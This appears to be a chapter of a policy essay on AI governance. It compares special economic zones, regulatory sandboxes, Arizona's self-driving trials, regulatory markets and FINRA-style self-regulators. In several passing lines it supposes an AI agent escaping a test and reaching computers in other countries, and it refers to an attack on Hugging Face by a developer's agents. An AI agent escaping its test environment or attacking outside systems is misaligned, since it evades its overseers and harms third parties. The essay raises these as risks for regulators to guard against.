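Shenzhen owed much of its success to its location. Sarah Moser, in her reply to Lutter, points out that the Pearl River Delta had long been a trading centre, with foreign links through emigrants and neighbouring Hong Kong. Investors who already had offices in Hong Kong could open a factory across the border. An empty site in a poor country has no neighbour like Hong Kong. Lutter himself notes that India's 2005 law on special economic zones was modelled in theory on China's, but was piecemeal in practice and led to little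 change.

The economist Lant Pritchett, another participant in that debate, raises a problem that even a well-located zone would face. Investors will build in a zone only if they believe the government's promise to leave it alone. A government that can make believable promises could probably improve institutions for the whole country and has little need of a zone, while investors have no reason to believe any other government's promise about one. A zone could still work for a government that is trustworthy but politically unable to reform everywhere at once. China's was arguably in that position around 1980, but Pritchett suspects the combination is rare.

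In 2022 Shenzhen used its special legislative powers to pass China's first local regulation to promote the AI industry, which lets companies test low-risk products before a national standard exists. It also passed rules on self-driving cars that settled who pays after a crash. But China's national rules on generative AI also apply in Shenzhen, so the city can experiment only where Beijing allows it.

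In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), Shaoda Wang and David Yang examined more than 600 Chinese policy trials since 1980 and found two reasons why the results could mislead the central government. In over 80% of the trials, the test sites were richer than the places that did not take part. Local officials who hoped for promotion also put extra money into making the trials succeed, and other places did not repeat this effort when the policy became national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem. For example, a policy was more likely to spread to the whole country if its test areas happened to receive an unrelated windfall from land sales during the trial.

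Suppose a new way of supervising medical AI would cut errors by 10% in an average city. The test city has better hospitals than most, which adds 5 percentage points, and its mayor wants the trial to look good and hires extra inspectors, which adds another 10. Errors fall by 25% in the trial, but they would fall by only 10% across the country. Choosing test cities at random would remove the bias from better hospitals, but the mayor would still hire the inspectors, so an evaluator would also have to record what each city spent and check whether other cities could afford it. Trials in American states have the same problem, since a governor who wants to be president also has a reason to make a trial look good.

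### Próspera

Honduras is an example of Pritchett's problem. Próspera is a private development on the island of Roatán whose backers include Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel. Under the revised 2013 law, special zones called ZEDEs could have their own rules, courts and taxes, as El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) describes. A business in Próspera could choose to follow the regulations of any of several foreign countries, or propose its own rules and buy insurance. One company used this freedom to offer an experimental gene therapy for about $25,000.

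The development company, Honduras Próspera Inc., appoints four of the nine members of the zone's council, and residents vote for the other five. Most decisions need a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so the company can usually block a rule change even if all five of the other members support it.

The zone opened in 2020, and its investors had legal protection for about two years before the Honduran Congress voted unanimously in April 2022 to repeal the law behind the zone. In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional because they violated provisions on national territory, the administration of justice and economic planning, according to Diario UNO's *La ciudad privada de América Latina*. El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras* reports that the justices were unanimous on this point but split eight to seven on whether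 to annul the zones from the beginning. The majority voted to do so, which means the zones' legal basis counts as never having been valid.

Honduras Próspera had already filed an international arbitration claim for about $10.7 billion, roughly a third of the country's annual output. The company has since reduced its claim to about $1.63 billion, though newspapers still repeat the original figure. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* reports the reduction and quotes an arbitration expert who expects a decision in 2028. Even the smaller claim is large compared with what the zone achieved. La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reports the company's own figures of about 600 registered businesses and 3,500 jobs at the peak, which puts the claim at about $466,000 per job.

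The company argues that the zone law guaranteed a transition of at least ten years and that investment treaties protect its rights for fifty years. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a constitutional lawyer, told La Prensa that the company has grounds to sue because it invested while the law was in force. But he said that nobody has taken its property and that it will have to prove how much it lost. The company says it missed out on about $1 billion of further investment, which will be hard to prove because the investment never happened.

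The zone's conflict with the state has continued since Nasry Asfura became president in January 2026, although his government wants foreign investors. In August it rejoined the World Bank's arbitration centre, which its predecessor had left. In September the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint for treason and usurping public functions against two men linked to Próspera. El Heraldo's *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera* reports that one had sworn in the other as the zone's "civil prosecutor", with powers over tax collection and public order that the constitution reserves for the state.

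Próspera was still operating in the autumn of 2026, but without the legal framework whose certainty had been its main attraction for investors. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that the company proposed talks with the government on 22 September. The first stage would establish which rules apply to its investment.

No independent study seems to have compared Próspera's businesses or residents with similar ones elsewhere in Honduras, so its record doesn't show that private rules produce bad results. It is much clearer evidence that a zone's legal powers may not last. An AI developer that moved its computers to such a zone would have to consider that the host country might repeal those powers before the developer had finished training a second generation of models.

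In the United States, Nevada's governor, Steve Sisolak, proposed a similar plan in 2021 for "Innovation Zones" in which a technology company could impose taxes and run courts and schools. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a company would have qualified by buying at least 78 square miles of land and investing $1 billion. The plan provoked an immediate backlash. Sisolak soon gave it up, and it never became law.

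### What sandboxes have achieved

A sandbox needs much less from its host, because the regulator stays in charge and the exemption soon ends. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one for financial technology firms. It chose firms with new products likely to benefit consumers, assigned each firm a case officer, and let the firms test their products on a limited number of customers for about six months.

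*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) measured whether entering the sandbox helped firms raise money. The authority accepted 118 firms in five groups between 2016 and 2019, and 56 of them had good enough data for the main analysis. The study compares firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. This is better than comparing entrants with firms in general, because the authority had judged all of these firms to be promising. After entering, firms raised about 15% (roughly $700,000) more capital than those still waiting. A second comparison, with 158 similar firms that never entered, gave nearly the same result.

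The probability of raising any money in a given quarter also rose by about half, from an average of 6.1%. This is hard to reconcile with the amount raised growing by only 15%, unless the typical deal became much smaller. The discrepancy probably comes from how the study measures capital. Most firms raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues use the logarithm of one plus the amount.

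Jiafeng Chen and Jonathan Roth showed in 2024 that percentages calculated in this way depend on the units. A firm that goes from nothing to $1 million gains 0.69 on this scale if the amounts are in millions of dollars, but 13.8 if they are in dollars. Entrants also raised more under other statistical methods, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the 15%.

The gain faded after about two years. It was larger for small and young firms, and smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. Foreign and first-time investors also became more common. This suggests that the sandbox helped firms understand the rules and reassured investors who knew little about the firms. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) also reports that entrants were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

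None of this evidence measures safety. In 2020 Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability, and the later results cover firms, not their customers. A sandbox could raise funding by making risky products look respectable. Investors might, for example, take admission to an AI sandbox as proof of safety and fund a system that officials had checked only for compliance with privacy law.

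Utah's programme applies more directly to AI. A 2024 state law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can offer a company lower penalties or time to fix violations while it tests a product. An agreement lasts up to a year, and the office can extend it once. The first participant, in late 2024, was ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers. In March 2025 the state passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what companies can do with users' data. The office had studied the subject for months and helped prepare the law, but ElizaChat's trial had barely begun, so the legislature learned mainly from research and interviews.

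A bolder trial began in January 2026, when Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system acted alone. Doctronic said its AI had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but this is the company's own figure and doesn't cover prescription renewals. Utah has announced only a few agreements, and none appears to have produced an independent evaluation yet.

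The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The Digital Omnibus postponed the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. A company in a sandbox that follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines, but it remains liable to anyone it harms. Spain started early with a pilot and chose 12 systems from 44 applications in April 2025. The main public result so far is a set of guides on complying with the AI Act, which Spain published in December 2025. The guides may help many small companies, but we can't yet tell whether the 12 systems became safer.

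Neither scheme offers much for frontier models. Doctronic needed relief from Utah's rules on who may practise medicine, but American frontier developers need no similar licence. Financial sandboxes limit harm by capping the number of customers, which would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because that began in a test with no customers.

### Self-driving cars in Arizona

Arizona went further than a sandbox and let companies test self-driving cars with almost no supervision. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order that told state agencies to support such tests. California had passed a law on self-driving cars in 2012 and took two more years to write its testing rules. It required companies to obtain a permit and, unlike Arizona, to report crashes and disclose every year how often drivers had to take over from the software.

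In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of 16 self-driving Uber cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them and criticised California's regulation. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and so failed to predict her path. Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

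Arizona might have had some warning if it had required Uber to report on its tests. After the crash, The New York Times obtained company documents showing that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the driver. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had reported about 5,600 miles in California, although the two companies may have counted interventions differently. Arizona's officials had no such figure for Uber because they had never asked for one.

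Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Herzberg had no say in the experiment and could not have known that the car approaching her was part of it.

Arizona's openness also had benefits. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, while California did not let it charge for such rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. A study by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles in several cities, found that the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The figures come from the company, but even a much smaller improvement would save many lives if the cars became common. Arizona may therefore have brought a safer technology forward by a few years.

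But Waymo had also tested its cars for years under California's permits and reporting rules. Arizona could have required the same reports and still allowed driverless taxis early, so most of the benefit did not depend on leaving Uber unsupervised.

The physical danger from Uber's cars stayed on Arizona's roads, and the governor could end it with a letter. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Tempe, it could reach computers in other countries before the governor knew it had escaped.

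## Polycentric governance and licensed private regulators

Supporters of polycentric governance want to divide authority among many bodies, without any city having to become a country. They also want to organise help between these bodies in advance. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Arizona, for example, authorities elsewhere could cut off its accounts, warn its targets or question its developer.

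The idea of polycentric governance comes from a 1961 article on American metropolitan areas by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren. Reformers at the time thought the many overlapping governments around a large city were wasteful and wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that formally independent governments can work as a system if they compete, contract with each other and have somewhere to settle their conflicts. Whether they do so in a particular place is an empirical question. One of their examples was Lakewood, California, a new city that decided which services it wanted and paid Los Angeles County to provide many of them, including policing.

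By this standard, fifty states that write AI laws without regard to one another are fragmented rather than polycentric. Polycentricity also differs from federalism, in which a constitution divides power between a nation and its states. In a polycentric system, several bodies, some of them private, may supervise the same company. Independent city-states are a different arrangement again, because they may share no rules with their neighbours.

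### Elinor Ostrom's conditions

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. She found that the lasting arrangements had several conditions in common. In 2010, Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for most of these conditions, but frontier AI only partly meets them.

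The communities had clear boundaries, so members knew who could use the resource and how much they could take. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Frontier developers are also easy to count for now, because training takes so much computing power. But more developers will enter as training gets cheaper, and nobody can list the users of a model whose weights are public.

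Farmers sharing irrigation water could easily monitor one another. In Spain, for example, a farmer waiting his turn could see whether the farmer before him had taken too much. AI developers can't see into one another's data centres, and outsiders usually know what a company is training only if it tells them. Hugging Face, for instance, found out about OpenAI's agents when they targeted it.

Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, because a small fine was often enough to remind people of the rule. This could work for a developer that files its incident reports late, but it doesn't suit the publication of dangerous model weights, where there may be no second offence to punish more heavily.

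Members could also settle disputes quickly. In Valencia, a water court of elected farmers still meets on Thursdays and decides cases on the spot. A standing panel of engineers could perhaps do the same for disputed test results, which developers and governments now take to court or negotiate in private.

Finally, larger systems were nested, with local groups inside regional ones. American states and EU members have a level of government above them, but no international body can give orders to AI companies.

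The lasting institutions that Ostrom studied were small, with between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on a shared resource. The people who made the rules also suffered if the rules failed. If a group of AI developers wrote its own rules, most of the people at risk would be outside the group. Ostrom's work therefore gives only weak support to industry self-regulation.

### Police departments and climate policy

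Ostrom's studies of policing bear more directly on which tasks need a large organisation. In 1970 she and her students compared three small Indianapolis suburbs, which had their own police, with similar neighbourhoods served by the city's much larger department. Suburban residents reported fewer crimes against them and faster police responses. In the Chicago area, two poor Black villages got roughly the same service as similar city neighbourhoods, although Chicago spent about fourteen times as much. The researchers relied heavily on residents' own reports and could not assign people to towns at random.

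A later study of 80 metropolitan areas found that small and medium-sized police departments did well at patrols, while larger organisations were better suited to running crime laboratories. Supervising a clinic's use of AI resembles patrolling because it depends on local knowledge, while testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities is more like laboratory work.

In 2010 Ostrom applied the same thinking to climate change. She argued that cities, states and companies should not wait for a global treaty, because local measures also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air, and can build the trust that a larger agreement needs. She acknowledged that some would free-ride and that polluting industries might move.

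The evidence since then is mixed. Angel Hsu and colleagues found in 2020 that about 60% of more than 1,000 European cities were on track to meet their emission targets. The Brookings Institution reported in the same year that roughly two thirds of the large American cities it could assess were behind on theirs. When northeastern US states put a price on power plants' emissions, plants in neighbouring states generated more electricity, which cancelled part of the reduction.

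Local climate action thus seems to achieve something, though less than promised. Climate damage also builds up gradually, so a city that cuts its emissions by a tenth does some good even if others do nothing. But if nine AI developers withhold a dangerous model and one other releases it, the nine may have delayed its release by only a few months.

### Regulatory markets

Lakewood's separation of deciding from doing has a counterpart in a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, but that leaving the details to industry gives private companies decisions that belong to voters. They propose a market in regulation:

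1. A government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which.
4. The regulator sets requirements, checks compliance and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the regulators against the outcome it set.

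A private regulator for banks might build software that samples a bank's transactions automatically and tests its AI systems. Hadfield and Clark think competition would lead private regulators to fund the invention of such tools, which government agencies are unlikely to build. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each.

They are much less hopeful about the standards bodies that governments now rely on. They paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had produced by mid-2022, and had to agree not to share the documents. Under its standard for managing AI systems, a company is to adopt objectives such as fairness but decides for itself what fairness requires. Engineers could settle the design of steam boilers among themselves because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but there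 is no such agreement on how a hiring system should treat different groups.

The weak point of licensing private regulators for frontier AI is that their outcomes are hard to measure. A government can count fraudulent transactions every month, but it cannot rank regulators by the number of catastrophes they have prevented. It could give each regulator a model with a deliberately hidden flaw and see which ones find it, much as inspectors try to smuggle fake weapons through airport security. This would measure how well regulators find flaws that the government already knows how to make.

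### Shopping for a lenient regulator

A company that must choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. To prevent this, Clark and Hadfield stipulated in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, that the government would hold all private regulators to its standard for achieving public goals, and that they would compete on matters such as price and convenience. This works only if officials notice when a regulator lowers its standard to win customers.

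Credit-rating agencies show what can happen if they don't. In the 1970s, American financial rules began to rely on ratings from officially recognised agencies. Companies chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, so a bank selling mortgage-backed securities could ask several agencies for preliminary views and hire the most generous. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. It later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities.

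The agencies also made honest mistakes, especially about how far house prices could fall. Until 2006, the government had very little power to supervise them. Hadfield and Clark want regular audits, so the case shows the danger of their model without those audits.

The number of approvals a developer needs matters a great deal. Suppose there are five regulators, each with an independent 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If a developer can try them one after another until one says yes, the chance that the model gets through is

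1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If the developer must commit to one regulator in advance, the chance is 10%, and if it needs approval from two, the chance is 1%.

Governments could also assign private regulators to companies instead of letting companies choose. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this approach with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had hired their own. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies in a similar way, but the final law only ordered a study.

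Assignment would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce new methods. A government could preserve some competition by giving more work to the regulators whose past findings held up best. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the market might support just two or three regulators, and officials would hesitate to close one. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, large companies had only four major auditors to choose from.

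### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom approved two laws that create parts of a regulatory market. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A company may pay market rates for its assessment, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors, for instance over conflicts of interest.

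Developers don't have to hire one, though, so a reckless company can go without an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a passed audit under these standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives a careful company some reason to buy an audit.

Earlier versions of SB 813 were more ambitious. Under a 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three-year terms to certify models, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* indicates that certification might have protected developers from liability. A later version, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission with a minimum standard and an advanced one. Dropping the commission makes the law weaker, but dropping the liability protection probably improves it, because a certificate from a friendly auditor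 could have defeated a victim's lawsuit.

The second law covers the auditors. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a state register may audit the controls that companies need to comply with California's AI laws. They may not audit their own work, or assign staff who, in the past year, were responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The agency can remove violators from the register. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor can still hope to get one afterwards.

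The register opens on 1 January 2029, almost 28 months after Newsom's signature. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it would double seven times in that period. The auditor must give its report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the state expected the 2025 version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is close to the regular budget of the federal testing centre.

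Neither law sets a safety outcome or requires developers to buy an audit. Illinois does require audits. Newsom's November recommendations would make testing mandatory in California, so the state may have started building a supply of auditors before creating demand for them.

### A self-regulator for AI

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body instead of a market. The body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of the money, so that the body could afford leading engineers and large-scale tests. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would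 have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would revise the tests perhaps every quarter and could coordinate a slowdown.

This would be much faster than legislation. Hassabis wanted the body to open "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported a few days later that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. But no such body appears to have opened by early December. The voluntary White House accord of September leaves a committee of each company's own board to enforce any fixes, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

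The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA, approves its rules and can change them. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law. Thomas (2026) supports this model in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* and argues that an AI version would also need a statute to make membership compulsory, make the rules binding, and exempt safety agreements from competition law. He would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. He would also let the supervising agency write its own rule if the body missed a deadline for writing one.

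The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, supports Thomas on the need for supervision. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange were avoiding certain prices, which kept their profit margins wide. The association had not stopped this, and in 1996 the SEC censured it and made it reform its supervision. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework*, likewise concludes from financial history that self-regulators can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

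If the private regulator needs a statute and an agency, Congress could give the agency the job instead. Thomas replies that in practice Congress won't pay civil servants the roughly $1 million a year that top AI engineers earn. He also thinks a board whose members the president cannot dismiss would be more independent than any agency now is. These are good reasons, but they also mean voters would have less control over the regulator. It would also have far fewer member firms than FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000, and could hardly expel one of five developers without a political fight.

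Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies worth at least $1 billion to get congressional approval to operate and to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This would give elected politicians the most direct control, but many members of Congress would be voting on companies whose technology they could not assess.

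### Leaving the rules to companies

Kevin Frazier would rely on competition between companies, with regulators in a supporting role. In *The Case for Private AI Governance*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, he argues that users can reward the companies with the best rules, and that companies are better than states at policy experiments. A startup can have more users than Wyoming has residents, and Google can change a policy without a public comment period and quickly see the effects. He adds that states seldom go back to check whether their laws worked.

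Frazier is right that companies have better data. A developer can show two versions of a warning to a million users each and know within days which one more of them heed. But the company decides whether anyone else learns the result. Facebook's researchers found by 2019 that Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, and the public read the research only after an employee leaked it in 2021. Frazier concedes that a company may hide a finding that would help the public but hurt its business. He suggests sandboxes in which companies share results with the state in return for lighter penalties.

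The argument also depends on a competitive market. If only three companies offer a model good enough for a hospital's needs and all three have weak rules on testing, the hospital can't choose a supplier with stronger rules. Changing supplier may also mean rebuilding software and retraining staff.

Even a market with a hundred developers would leave out people who are not customers. If an AI agent steals a non-customer's bank records, the victim can't punish the agent's developer by cancelling a subscription. Private governance suits matters such as tone, privacy settings or how a chatbot refuses a request, where the user notices poor quality and bears most of the harm from it.

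### One international body or many

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in 2020 whether international AI governance should have one centre or many, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. A central body has more political weight. Small countries can follow one forum more easily than twenty, and governments have less chance to choose whichever forum suits them. However, a central body takes years to create and may be hard to change afterwards. It also has to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak ones that many do. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could do good, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They advised watching whether the existing bodies learned to coordinate.

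So far, international AI governance bodies have multiplied faster than they have coordinated. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, cites a 2024 United Nations count of membership in the seven most important international AI initiatives. Only the G7 countries were party to all seven, and about a hundred countries were party to none. The network looks polycentric to a member such as Canada, but those hundred countries have no seat in it.

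In his 2025 book on the subject, Maas still declines to offer a single blueprint. He sees value in dispersed institutions that experiment and learn from each other. Chesterman, who reviewed the book, finds this too optimistic. He objects that Maas often writes about what "we" should do, even though a few companies decide what to build and when to release it, and the states that could restrain them have conflicting aims. He also thinks major changes to the global order usually require a crisis.

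Chesterman's exception is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A few companies made most of those chemicals, just as a few companies now make most frontier models. But the chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. An AI developer that gives up a dangerous capability may have no equally profitable product to replace it.

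The 2020 comparison therefore holds up fairly well, though speed now matters more. Cihon, Maas and Kemp worried about how long a central body would take, and AI's pace has made that worry more serious. It has also made waiting for dispersed bodies to organise themselves riskier.

### Stopping one dangerous release

Many institutions can contribute to finding a danger, but someone needs the legal power to act on it.

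| Design | Must developers take part? | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Yes | Possibly the private regulator, depending on the powers in its licence |
| California's SB 813 | No | Nobody under this law |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not at first | Nobody at first; later, failing a test would keep a model off the US market |
| Thomas's version | Yes | The self-regulator, through required tests; its supervising agency could suspend a released model |

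A test before release can also come too late. The test Hassabis describes would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model involved had not been released. Thomas would require models to pass safety evaluations before a developer used them internally, which is closer to what that case needed. Even then, somebody has to run the first dangerous test, so a regulator would have to inspect the developer's test environment as well as the model.

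Courts may limit how quickly a private body can act alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. An AI self-regulator that wanted to shut down a model overnight would probably need its supervising agency to review the decision just as quickly.

The scheme would also have limited reach. Thomas would bar cloud companies from offering foreign models that had not passed the American tests. He expects this to restrict businesses more effectively than individuals, who can get around a block or run published weights on their own computers.

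Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT is perhaps the closest thing so far to a polycentric response. The Italian data protection authority acted alone, but two weeks later the European Data Protection Board set up a task force so that the other authorities could exchange information and coordinate. Meanwhile, people in France could still use ChatGPT.
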